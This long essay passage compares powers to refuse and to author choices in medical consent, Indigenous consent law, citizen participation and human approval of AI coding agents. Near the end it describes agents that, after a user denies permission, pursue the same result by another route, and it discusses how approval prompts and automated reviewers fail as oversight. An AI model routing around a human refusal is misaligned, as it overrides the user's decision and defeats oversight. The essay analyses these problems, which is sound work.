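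Refusing can also be hard to separate from demanding. In a later case, the Court of Appeal (2023) considered a quadriplegic prisoner who wanted boiled sweets, biscuits and crisps. The organisation responsible for his care would give him only soft food, because it thought he might choke to death. He could refuse the soft food, but he couldn't pick up a biscuit himself. A person who depends on others for ordinary things may need their help to do what most people can do by ignoring medical advice.

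There are good reasons to limit what patients can demand. A patient who refuses treatment is asking to be left alone, but one who demands it is asking doctors to use their time, skill and often public money on something they may believe is harmful. These reasons apply much less to limiting what the woman can ask of her planner. If she tells it to look for carpentry jobs, nobody has to hire her or act against their conscience.

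The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, discusses some sociologists' suspicion that talk of patient autonomy only appears to challenge doctors' authority. On their view, "patient autonomy" is just a right to refuse what professionals offer and go without, and professionals keep control by deciding what to offer. A patient who signs the consent form may also bear formal responsibility if the treatment fails, even if he felt powerless when he signed.

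O'Neill agrees that rights of refusal matter greatly, because they protect patients from coerced treatment. But she argues that they don't secure any distinctive form of independence, and that using them doesn't require a capacity for reflective choice. A patient can refuse an operation after weeks of thought or on impulse. She thinks consent procedures may become a burden or a ritual where options are few.

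O'Neill also doubts that independence is always worth having. One of her students ran naked across Broadway with a group of men and said she had finally proved that she was autonomous. O'Neill wondered whether she had just followed the men's lead. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts that O'Neill found a serious problem in how medical ethicists think about autonomy and consent, but considers her solution inadequate. A defender of refusal can also agree with her about the problem, and say that a patient needs protection from coercion far more than he needs to design his own treatment. This is persuasive for someone who sees a surgeon twice in his life, but less so for the woman, whose planner controls what she can do every day.

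### Cancelling a movement

If people could only veto what their brains had already started, the woman would be no worse off than anyone else. The physiologist Benjamin Libet came close to this view after experiments in the 1980s in which people moved a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it and reported when they first felt the intention to move. Electrical activity called the readiness potential slowly builds up in the brain before such movements. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that Libet found this buildup began about 350 milliseconds before people were aware of intending to move. Many readers concluded that conscious will comes too late to matter, but Libet thought it could still veto the movement, much as someone who feels an urge to hit another person can hold back.

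In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late a person can cancel a movement. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the experiment as a game against a computer. After a green light came on, participants waited about two seconds and then pressed a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points for pressing it before a red light came on. In the first phase, the red light came on at random. The researchers used brain recordings from this phase to train the computer to recognise the readiness potential. The computer then tried to predict each press and turn on the red light in time to stop it.

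The participants could cancel a press if the red light appeared more than about 200 milliseconds before the foot began to move. If it appeared later, they couldn't help moving. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which presents the research group's own conclusions, adds that this point of no return probably varies from one attempt to the next. It therefore advises against letting a machine carry out a critical action as soon as it detects a readiness potential. The machine would respond faster, but the person would lose the chance to reconsider.

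Other researchers have put the limit elsewhere. *Probing for Intentions* cites an estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett of about 130 milliseconds, but warns that interrupting people to ask about their intentions may change how those intentions form. According to *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, people can even stop a movement that has partly begun, as long as muscle activity or force has not crossed a threshold.

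These results show that the readiness potential doesn't make a movement inevitable. They give less support to Libet's idea of a conscious veto, because the participants stopped in response to a red light. Critics of Libet have also long argued that unconscious brain activity might prepare a veto just as it prepares a movement.

A more basic objection is that Libet's participants had already made the important decision when they agreed to take part. *The performance of mind* argues that they therefore consciously intended to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. If so, each participant's brain was carrying out a plan she had adopted, and the veto let her stop one step of it. The woman with the planner has no plan of her own for the proposals to carry out.

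*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which deliberate choices did not seem to produce the readiness potential that Libet found with arbitrary ones, so choosing a career may work quite differently from flexing a finger. The article also notes that doing the right thing sometimes requires a positive action. A man who sees a child fall into a pond can't save her just by suppressing his worse impulses; he has to jump in.

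### Accepting text that an AI wrote

People who write with an AI accept or reject its proposals, so experiments on writing can show what refusal is like in practice. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version for communicating their opinion in 2,835 of 4,503 cases, or 63%. In 1,477 of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

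Frankfurt and Dworkin could take this as evidence that people can make an AI's words their own. The paper also cites earlier research in which writers still felt clearly in control of text they had produced with AI. But the 1,477 cases are only about a third of the total, and these writers could do much more than refuse a draft. They had already worked out what they thought by writing it down, and they could change the AI's wording. The result is therefore better evidence about people who share authorship with an AI than about people who can only refuse its drafts.

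The writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) responded to AI suggestions as they wrote, and could accept one, ask for another or type something else. In interviews, they said they tended to accept text that fitted their general position or at least, as one put it, "didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another agreed with suggested points that they hadn't thought of while writing. Some admired the prose so much that they credited the AI with expertise.

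These writers seem to have used their power to refuse mainly to keep out statements they disagreed with. That is sensible, but it lets the AI choose among the arguments they would accept. Someone who supports a new bus lane might agree with separate paragraphs about air quality, shop trade and children's safety. If the AI suggests the one about shops, she may publish an argument that has nothing to do with why she wants the lane. The interviews show how this can happen, but interviews can't show how often it does or whether it changes people's opinions.

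People can also give less specific reasons for accepting a suggestion than for rejecting one. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) sorted the reasons people gave when an AI suggested additions to their writing. For suggested theories, people cited irrelevance, contradiction or factual errors in 38 rejections and gave no specific reason in only three. For suggested interpretations, they expressed only vague approval in 15 acceptances, about twice the number for the next most common reason. This doesn't prove that they accepted carelessly, since someone who finds no mistake may have less to report than someone who finds one.

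Raz's requirement of mental abilities is another reason to care how people reach their decisions. To plan a life, a person has to be able to imagine possibilities and work out which she wants. The woman could practise this by writing down what she hoped for before she looked at each of the planner's proposals, much as the writers in the first experiment wrote their own paragraphs before they saw the AI's. She could then compare each proposal with what she had written, even if the planner never read it.

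## Indigenous peoples' consent and the right to set priorities

Communities, too, can decide what they want before anyone brings them a plan, and Indigenous peoples have long fought for the right to do so. Typically, a company wants to open a mine or lay a pipeline on land where a people has lived for centuries, and a government that claims to own the minerals asks the people to agree. Under international standards, governments should seek free, prior and informed consent, which people give without pressure, before anyone approves the project, and knowing how it will affect them. Governments, courts and Indigenous peoples disagree about what should happen if a people refuses, and about who should decide what the land is for in the first place.

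### Both powers in one article

The United Nations (2007) set out these standards in its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under Article 3, Indigenous peoples have a right to self-determination, by which they freely determine their political status and pursue their own development. Article 4 adds a right to govern their internal and local affairs and to have the means to fund this.

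The first paragraph of Article 32 gives Indigenous peoples the right to determine priorities and strategies for developing or using their territories. A people could use this right to decide that a valley is for salmon and hunting before any company takes an interest in it. The second paragraph gives them something close to a power to refuse. It requires states to consult them in good faith "in order to obtain their free and informed consent" before approving a project that affects their land. By then, someone else has already drawn up the project. A government that respected only the second paragraph could propose one mine after another without ever asking the people whether they wanted mining.

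The words "in order to obtain" have caused much of the argument, because a state can try to obtain consent and fail. Other articles of the Declaration are stricter. Article 10 bars states from relocating a people without its consent, and Article 29 requires them to ensure that nobody stores hazardous materials on its land without consent. Article 30 lets armed forces use Indigenous land without agreement if a relevant public interest justifies it. The drafters included neither a flat prohibition nor an explicit exception for ordinary development projects, although they wrote both elsewhere in the Declaration.

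This is the best textual argument against reading a general veto into Article 32. Article 26 supports the opposite reading, because it gives Indigenous peoples the right to own and control their traditional lands, and people who control land can normally stop others from digging it up.

### Whether consent means a veto

In the UN Human Rights Council's *Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples* (2009), James Anaya, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, rejected a general "veto power". He treated consent as the objective of consultation, and thought it mattered more the greater a measure's impact. In his view, if a measure would significantly and directly affect a people's life or territory, there is a strong presumption against going ahead without their consent. He thought the Declaration required consent for relocation and toxic waste.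 He also cited the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' ruling that Suriname needed the Saramaka people's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

Anaya wanted to prevent either side from imposing its will on the other. He asked states to negotiate before making up their minds, and asked Indigenous peoples to avoid inflexible positions when a measure served a legitimate public interest. This is sensible advice for negotiators, but it doesn't settle which side gets its way when honest negotiations fail and the project must either go ahead or not.

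Four years later, Anaya gave refusal more weight in *Extractive industries and indigenous peoples* (2013). He wrote that, as a general rule, nobody should extract minerals, oil or gas in an Indigenous people's territory without that people's consent. A state that wanted to proceed anyway would have to prove that the project limited no rights, or that any limits were necessary and proportionate to a valid public purpose. Raising revenue would not be a sufficient purpose. An impartial court should be able to review the state's decision.

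But he began that report with what he called a preferred model, in which Indigenous peoples start and control their own enterprises. He noted that some nations in North America already owned companies that produced oil and gas or managed electricity. He wanted states to help other peoples build the necessary skills, and to favor their permit applications over those of outside companies. He also admitted that the vast majority of Indigenous peoples lacked the money and expertise to do this, so for the foreseeable future most would be responding to proposals made by others.

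In his report, Anaya also argued that states should not make education, health care or infrastructure depend on accepting a project. A government that does this weakens the power to refuse by making the consequences of refusal worse. For example, if a village has no clinic, the government might offer to build one only if the village agrees to a mine. The villagers can still say no, but they will go without something the state owed them anyway.

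*Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, brought consent closer to a power to shape proposals. Under its interpretation, the duty to "consult and cooperate" gives Indigenous peoples a right to influence the outcome, and the study suggests that they may respond to a proposal with a different one. Consultation should begin at a project's design stage, and the people should help decide how the consultation will work. Their consent must be explicit, and they must have chances to review and renew it.

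The study argues that debating whether Indigenous peoples have a "veto" undermines the legitimacy of consent. Papillon and Rodon (2017), in *Indigenous Consent and Natural Resource Extraction*, also want to move beyond that debate, and would have Canadian governments treat Indigenous peoples as co-equals in making decisions. The objection to the word has some merit. If a woman refuses to sell her garden to a supermarket, people don't usually call her refusal a veto, because they accept that the garden is hers. Calling an Indigenous people's refusal a veto can suggest that the state was entitled to the land and the people got in its way.

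People whose river is about to be dammed need to know whether their refusal will stop the dam. The Expert Mechanism says that a state that goes ahead after a refusal enters a "legal grey area" and risks court challenges. Carleton University (2023) found that cautious official language, including a statement from British Columbia, describes seeking consent but does not specify what happens if a people withholds it.

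### Haida Nation

The Supreme Court of Canada's 2004 decision in *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* concerned logging on the islands of Haida Gwaii. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Haida people had claimed title to the islands for more than 100 years without legal recognition. In 1961, British Columbia licensed a large forestry firm to log part of the islands, and it later renewed the licence.

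The Supreme Court of Canada held that the province had to consult the Haida even though they had not yet proved their title. How much it had to do depended on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. A government facing a weak claim might only have to give notice and discuss any concerns, while a strong claim might require it to give written reasons, change its plans and let the people take part formally in the decision. But the court said there was "no duty to agree", and that consultation gave Indigenous groups no veto over the use of land "pending final proof of the claim". It added that even after proof, a government would not need consent in every case.

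The court had a good reason for this, because an unproven claim may be wrong, and if every claimant could stop all use of the land, making a claim would have the same effect as winning it. But under this rule, the harm from delay falls mostly on the claimants. The Haida wanted to protect their right to harvest red cedar, and loggers could cut down old trees long before a court decided who owned them. The judges partly addressed this by saying that the government may have to avoid irreparable harm while a strong claim is pending. British Columbia did not recognise Haida title throughout the islands until 2024, twenty years after the ruling.

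Proving title gives an Indigenous people much more control over its land. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the same court held that Aboriginal title includes "the right to decide how the land will be used", a phrase quoted in *The Squamish Nation Assessment Process* (Bruce and Hume, 2015). As the Expert Mechanism explains, a government then needs the title holders' consent unless it can justify overriding them. To do so, it must have consulted them, have a compelling and substantial objective, act proportionately, and not substantially deprive future generations of the benefit of the land. In Canadian law, then, the strongest power to refuse comes from a right to set priorities, since title holders can refuse a mine because they have the right to decide how the land is used.

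### The Squamish Nation's own assessment

The Squamish Nation, whose territory lies on the coast near Vancouver, gained some of this power without first proving its title. In 2013, a company proposed a plant in the heart of that territory to liquefy natural gas for export. Provincial and federal agencies normally assess such projects. Ratcliff, a law firm whose lawyers wrote about the case, says that in these assessments the government tends to treat First Nations like any other stakeholder, when it should treat them as governments.

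The Squamish Nation decided to run its own assessment. No legislation gave it the authority to do this, so it made the process binding through contract law, according to Aaron Bruce Law's *Squamish Nation Environmental Assessment Process* (2024). The developers signed an agreement that the Squamish review would be separate from the official ones and that the Nation could ask for different information. *Squamish Nation EA Process* (Bruce, 2021) lists the later steps as coordinating with the official agencies, assessing the project and agreeing on a certificate.

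In June 2015, the Squamish Nation set 25 conditions for the Woodfibre LNG project. Chief Bill Williams, its lead negotiator on rights and title, told the provincial assessment office that it was not enough for the company to accept them. Unless a legal agreement bound the company, he wrote, the government could not claim to have accommodated the Nation's rights. The Nation voted to approve such an agreement that October. In Pique Newsmagazine's *Squamish Nation grants environmental certificate to Woodfibre LNG*, Chief Ian Campbell called it a way to enforce the conditions and "not an endorsement of the project".

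The agreement on the Woodfibre LNG plant let the Squamish Nation decide more than whether the plant could go ahead. LNG Industry's *Squamish Nation demands greater say in Woodfibre LNG project* (2015) reports that the Nation could choose the cooling technology, approve management plans and monitor compliance. Nine conditions concerned a pipeline and a compressor station that another company, FortisBC, would build. BIV (2016) reports that FortisBC agreed to move the station and reroute the pipeline.

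A community asked only to approve FortisBC's plan could have rejected the whole pipeline because of the station's location, or accepted the station to get the pipeline. If the company was willing to negotiate, a refusal might have led it to offer another site, but the community would have had to wait to find out. The Squamish could say what they objected to and what would satisfy them, and then hold the companies to those conditions. They had also investigated the project themselves, so they did not have to rely on questions someone else had chosen.

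The deal brought the Nation substantial benefits. REMI Network reported about $226 million in annual and milestone payments under agreements made in 2018, and BOE Report (2018) said the Nation would also receive nine parcels of land. Woodfibre LNG (2026) cites the process as proof that projects run more smoothly when Indigenous nations help make the decisions. The company has an interest in saying so, and the lawyers who describe the process worked on it, so neither is an independent judge of how well it protected the land.

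The Nation's power had limits too. A company, not the Squamish, decided that the site might suit a gas plant, and setting 25 conditions on a plant is different from deciding how to use a stretch of coast. A process based on contract also needs a developer willing to sign. If this one had refused, the Nation could have gone to court, but under *Haida Nation* it would have had no veto while its title remained unproven. Its bargaining power probably came partly from the delay and bad publicity a dispute would have caused.

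*The Transformative Potential of Indigenous-Driven Approaches* (Papillon and Rodon, 2019) argues that Indigenous peoples can influence what consent means in practice by building their own procedures while the law is unsettled. It compares the Squamish process with the mining policy of the Cree Nation of James Bay. One advantage of a general policy over a review of a single project is that a people can set the terms before a company has invested in a particular mine. Setting terms that early is closer to the right to set priorities in the first paragraph of Article 32.

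Neither method guarantees that the members of a people agree with one another. The Expert Mechanism treats consent as a collective right that no individual member can exercise, so a Squamish member who opposed the plant could not stop it alone. Papillon and Rodon therefore want to tie joint decisions with governments to discussion within each community.

### Consent agreements in British Columbia

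British Columbia has since given some Indigenous refusals a basis in legislation. Its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (2019) lets the province agree with an Indigenous government to make certain decisions jointly, or to obtain that government's consent before making them. The province signed the first consent agreement in 2022 with the Tahltan Central Government, covering the environmental assessment of a plan to reopen the Eskay Creek gold and silver mine. A second, in 2023, covered changes at the Red Chris copper and gold mine. The Tahltan no longer depend on a company's willingness to sign a contract, but each agreement still concerns a project that a company proposed.

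British Columbia had let prospectors register mineral claims online without anyone consulting the First Nations whose territory contained the minerals. In December 2025, in a case brought by the Gitxaała and Ehattesaht First Nations, a majority of the province's Court of Appeal held that the 2019 Act had brought the Declaration into provincial law with immediate effect, and that the claims system was inconsistent with Article 32(2). The ruling gave First Nations a stronger right to be consulted, but that right depended on an Act the legislature could change, and Premier David Eby responded that his government would amend it.

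In 2021, Canada's parliament passed an Act to implement the Declaration, but Action Canada's *Decolonizing the Natural Resource Sector* (2025) finds that gaps remain in how governments carry out consent. In February 2025, the Federal Court ruled for the Kebaowek First Nation in a dispute over a nuclear waste facility near the Ottawa River. The judge held that the Declaration required more robust consultation aimed at agreement but did not give the Nation a veto. The Declaration's wording on hazardous waste is among its strictest, so the ruling shows how reluctant Canadian courts are to treat consent as an absolute condition.

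A few months later, the Building Canada Act gave the federal cabinet power to designate projects as in the national interest. Ministers must first consult affected Indigenous peoples. But once cabinet designates a project, the law treats the findings needed for its federal permits as favourable, and later consultation is largely about conditions. Anaya had warned in 2013 against treating consent as "simply a yes to a predetermined decision". A people that enters the discussion at this stage may win useful conditions, but cabinet has already settled whether the project should go ahead.

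### Refusing to be asked

Some Indigenous peoples reject the state's right to ask for their consent. Anaya allowed for this in his 2013 report. He said that if a people clearly opposes a project and declines to be consulted, the state should stop insisting on consultation and accept that the people has withheld its consent.

The anthropologist Audra Simpson gives such refusals a much larger role in *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014), a study of Kahnawà:ke, the Mohawk community near Montreal to which she belongs. Many Mohawks there do not regard themselves as Canadians or Americans. They are citizens of their own nation, part of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, which is older than Canada or the United States. Simpson contrasts their refusal with the usual politics of recognition, in which Indigenous people ask a state to acknowledge their culture or rights and so accept its authority to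 decide.

One of Simpson's examples is the Iroquois Nationals lacrosse team, which missed the 2010 world championship in England because British officials would not admit the players on Haudenosaunee passports and the players would not travel on Canadian or American ones. On Simpson's view, the players were acting as citizens of a nation that issues its own passports, and accepting another country's would have conceded that their nation had no authority to do so. If we thought of refusal only as a way to block a proposal, we would leave this out and conclude that they gained nothing and lost the chance to play.

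Simpson's argument seriously challenges anyone who ranks refusing below authoring, since a people can assert a whole political order by saying no. But this order already existed. The players had Haudenosaunee passports to offer in place of the ones they rejected, and Kahnawà:ke makes its own laws, including membership rules that Simpson shows its residents arguing over bitterly. Without such institutions, the same refusal would have been a protest but not an exercise of another government's authority. Simpson could answer that the institutions survive partly because people keep refusing to replace them with Canada's. If so, refusing and authoring depend on each other, and a people that gave up one might eventually lose the other.

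A power to refuse does most for self-determination when the people who hold it also have institutions for setting their own priorities. The Squamish could judge a gas plant against conditions they had written, and the Mohawk players could refuse one passport because they held another, but the 100 citizens in the assembly example have no such institutions.

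## When a human approval role is a token one

When the Squamish set terms for the gas plant, they had their own lawyers and had run their own review. Many people who formally approve plans have neither. Their role may be a token one, in which they formally take part but cannot change the result. The best-known guide to recognising such roles comes from American city planning in the 1960s.

### Eight rungs

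Sherry Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, argued that citizens participate only to the extent that they have power. Most of her examples came from anti-poverty work and from Model Cities, a federal programme that paid cities to plan and then rebuild poor neighbourhoods. She ranked citizens' roles by how much power they gave people to determine the outcome:

| Rung | What citizens do | One of Arnstein's examples |
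|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to officials' plans | Residents sign a proposal for a service centre without learning that it will only refer them to the same old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to change them | A father complains that a hospital sent his dying baby home, and officials invite him to child-care classes |
| 3. Informing | Hear what officials intend | Residents endorse a playground plan after a technical talk that most of them can't follow |
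| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | Residents answer one survey after another |
| 5. Placation | Advise, or sit on boards where others can outvote them | Officials pick a few "worthy" poor people for a school board |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | Philadelphia residents win the right to review and initiate plans |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the decision-making power | New Haven residents prepare their city's whole plan |
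| 8. Citizen control | Run a programme or institution | Alabama farmers elect the board of their own marketing cooperative |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation nonparticipation and the next three tokenism. On those three rungs, people may speak and even be heard, but nobody has to act on what they say.

Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" does not give the veto its own rung. The veto appears in her account of partnership in Philadelphia and again under delegated power, where citizens and officials plan separately and the citizens have a veto if negotiations fail. She thought this arrangement suited residents who were too embittered to plan jointly with city hall. In both cases, the people with the veto could also plan or negotiate.

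The 100 citizens in the assembly example are harder to place on Arnstein's ladder. They can stop a law, which an advisory committee can't, so they stand above the token rungs as long as they can use that power. But they can't negotiate over a draft, and negotiation is what Arnstein meant by partnership.

### Philadelphia and New Haven

Philadelphia applied for a Model Cities grant in early 1967 without consulting any of the target neighbourhood's quarter of a million residents, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Model Cities*. Arnstein describes how officials brought the application, more than 400 pages long, to a hastily called meeting and asked community leaders to endorse it. One leader threatened a protest unless residents got a couple of weeks to read it and recommend changes. The residents returned with their own version of the section on citizen participation,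 and the city included it word for word.

Under the new rules, the residents' organisation, the Area Wide Council, held five of the eleven seats on the policy-making committee. Officials could not send a plan to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. The organisation could also initiate plans, and its proposals included a land bank and an experimental income scheme for 900 poor families. A contract worth more than $20,000 a month paid for its organisers, planners and other technical staff.

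The city council still had the final veto under federal law, but the Area Wide Council, a federation of neighbourhood groups, believed it had enough local support to negotiate over any last-minute objections.

On 15 August 1969, the month after Arnstein's article appeared, the North City Area Wide Council and some residents sued the federal housing department, the mayor and others to have the organisation reinstated as the programme's citizen participation unit. An opinion by Judge Biggs shows that the case, *North City Area Wide Council, Inc. v. Romney*, was still before an appeals court in December 1971. An organisation whose official standing depends on others can lose its veto if they withdraw that standing.

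In New Haven, Connecticut, about 300 residents attended a meeting on a proposed grant application and demanded to know why they had had no part in writing it. The director of the local anti-poverty agency told them that the meeting was an example of participation. To prove it, he asked for a show of hands for and against each component, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood, since few people would vote against either.

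Those residents could vote on one component at a time, which the assembly can't do. But the vote didn't let them say which services they wanted most or who should run them. New Haven residents later demanded control of the programme, and the Hill neighbourhood's own corporation won the power to prepare the entire plan. It received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant to hire staff and consultants, and it held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that would review the plan.

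Money mattered in these cases partly because it bought independent advice. In Providence, Rhode Island, Black residents pointed out that officials wanted to put four of six small playgrounds in the white half of a neighbourhood. A city official answered with a long explanation of land costs, and the residents gave in and endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that fairer options existed, and an adviser working for the residents might have pointed them out.

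People also need to know early what else is possible. Arnstein mentions surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted playgrounds. Most of them didn't know their options, and she thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was one. Similarly, someone who sees only a finished draft may approve it because she doesn't know what it left out.

The power to propose didn't guarantee a real role either. Arnstein quotes evaluators from OSTI, a firm hired to train residents in the north-eastern Model Cities programmes. They found that city staff usually did the planning, while residents served as a watchdog and finally as the "rubber stamp". Where residents were responsible for the plans, they had too little time and independent technical help to produce anything but very traditional ideas.

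### Criticisms of the ladder

Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification. Residents disagreed among themselves, as did officials, and she thought there might be 150 rungs in practice. She also listed objections to community control, including that it costs more, encourages separatism and lets local opportunists enrich themselves. She took these objections seriously, along with the reply that everything else had failed.

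The political scientist Archon Fung objected in 2006 that the ladder both measures people's influence and ranks more influence as better. More control for one group is not always better. For example, neighbours with complete control over local housing might use it to keep out a shelter for homeless people. The neighbours would be on the top rung, but the people who needed the shelter would have no say.

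Tritter and McCallum, in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, make a related criticism based on health services in five countries. They argue that Arnstein's exclusive emphasis on power limits how services can respond to the need to involve their users. A woman with diabetes may want her clinic to listen to what she knows about living with a treatment, without wanting to run the clinic.

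One of Arnstein's own examples also fits her ladder badly. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that these shops gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, the fourth rung, yet it changed the plan. Arnstein could fairly reply that the residents depended on the planners' willingness to listen, but a low rung still doesn't prove that people had no effect.

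The ladder also treats power as one quantity, so it can't be used to rank someone who can only veto plans against someone who can only propose them. It is more useful to judge an approval role by whether the people in it have what the Area Wide Council had: early information, their own advisers, money, a constituency and the power to propose plans.

### Officials who approve recommendations

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products such as medical devices.

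The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

An overseer who can reverse an output has a power that the assembly lacks once its 30 days are over. But Article 14 gives her no power to decide what the system is for or which options it considers. The Act's stated aim for oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to provide self-government, so a fairer test is whether overseers are in a position to catch mistakes.

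The original wording of the European Commission's *Article 26* helps by requiring organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. However, this support comes from the organisation that chose to use the system, so the overseer may have no independent advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) also finds that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

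Suppose an official has to sign off 60 recommended refusals of housing benefit before she goes home. Agreeing with a recommendation takes one click, but if she overrides it, she has to write a page of reasons and her manager asks why she is behind. She has all the powers in Article 14 and knows about automation bias, but her working conditions push her to agree. Giving her more time, and asking for reasons whichever way she decides, would probably help more than another warning.

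She also answers to her employer, while the people who lose their benefit have no say in how she does the job. The Area Wide Council's leaders answered to the neighbourhood that would have to live with the plans.

### People who approve an AI agent's actions

The best figures on human approval come from companies that make coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user. These agents have usually asked permission by default before taking actions that might do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval.

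OpenAI has seen similar behaviour with its agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced restrictions. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program.

People who switch approval off can still be paying attention. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of Anthropic's research, says that new users auto-approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A user who watches an agent work and steps in when it goes wrong may be overseeing it better than one who clicks "yes" every time.

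Unlike the assembly, these users also have the power to decide what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier credited users with about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. Someone who designs a program and then accepts every command may still be the program's author in an important sense.

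According to Anthropic's figures, users reject 39% of an agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Part of the difference must be that most single actions are routine. But a plan is also easier to judge, because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve.

A single approval request often gives people very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products on the market show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In one, the prompt was for permission to run a routine-looking setup file, but approving it authorised whatever code the file contained. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human check is meaningful only if the person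 can independently see what the agent is doing.

The table compares these roles by the features that helped the Area Wide Council.

| | Area Wide Council | Official under the AI Act | User of a coding agent | The assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early information | Won time to review the application, then joined in planning | Article 14 covers the system while it is in use | Sets the task, but may see only raw commands | Sees finished drafts |
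| Independent advisers | Hired its own | Not required | None unless she finds them | None |
| Money or support | Over $20,000 a month | Support from her employer | Her own time and money | None |
| Constituency | Neighbourhood groups | None required | Often acts for herself | None required |
| Power to propose | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Some developers now offer more than a yes-or-no choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes platforms that let people review a plan in advance, change a proposed action or redirect an agent mid-task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that agents could confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting. These changes give the person part of the power to author what the agent does.

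### Approval rates and better tests

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that the human role is a token one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses nine of the dangerous requests and approves everything else, while a careless one refuses nine requests at random. Both approve 99.1% of requests, but the careful reviewer stops nine dangerous actions and the careless one stops about 0.09 on average.

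OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a separate AI agent that can approve Codex's actions in the user's place, approves almost every request, but clearly not blindly. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 99.1% of real requests and refused 90.3% of invented test cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. Its approval rate on real requests was higher than that of Claude Code's human users.

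Interviews can help explain why people approve requests, but they don't measure how well people review them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

Planting errors tests human approval more directly. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

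The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes a similar decline as a hypothesis for future research. Refusing prompts at random, at the 3% rate Anthropic reports for ordinary users, would have caught about 3% of the planted commands, so the testers were probably paying some attention, but not nearly enough to make approval a good safeguard.

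These figures warrant caution because the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone protecting her company's data. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, using the results to justify making auto mode the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A good test should include sound proposals too, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error. Even a small test can expose a very inattentive reviewer. An assembly that catches half of all serious flaws would miss ten independent planted flaws in a row less than once in 1,000 tries.

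Planted errors test whether people are paying attention, but attentive people can still have a token role. The New Haven crowd was mostly hostile and knew what it objected to, but the director used the meeting as proof of participation. So we also need to see what happens after people object. If an assembly rejects 20 drafts and the AI keeps resubmitting 18 of them, changing only the wording, until they pass, the rejections have mostly caused delay.

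AI agents can create a similar problem without any intention to deceive. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way to do a task after a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the method. But if she refused a command to delete old customer records because she wanted to keep them, the agent might delete them with a different command. She would then lose the records even though her refusal had stopped the first command.

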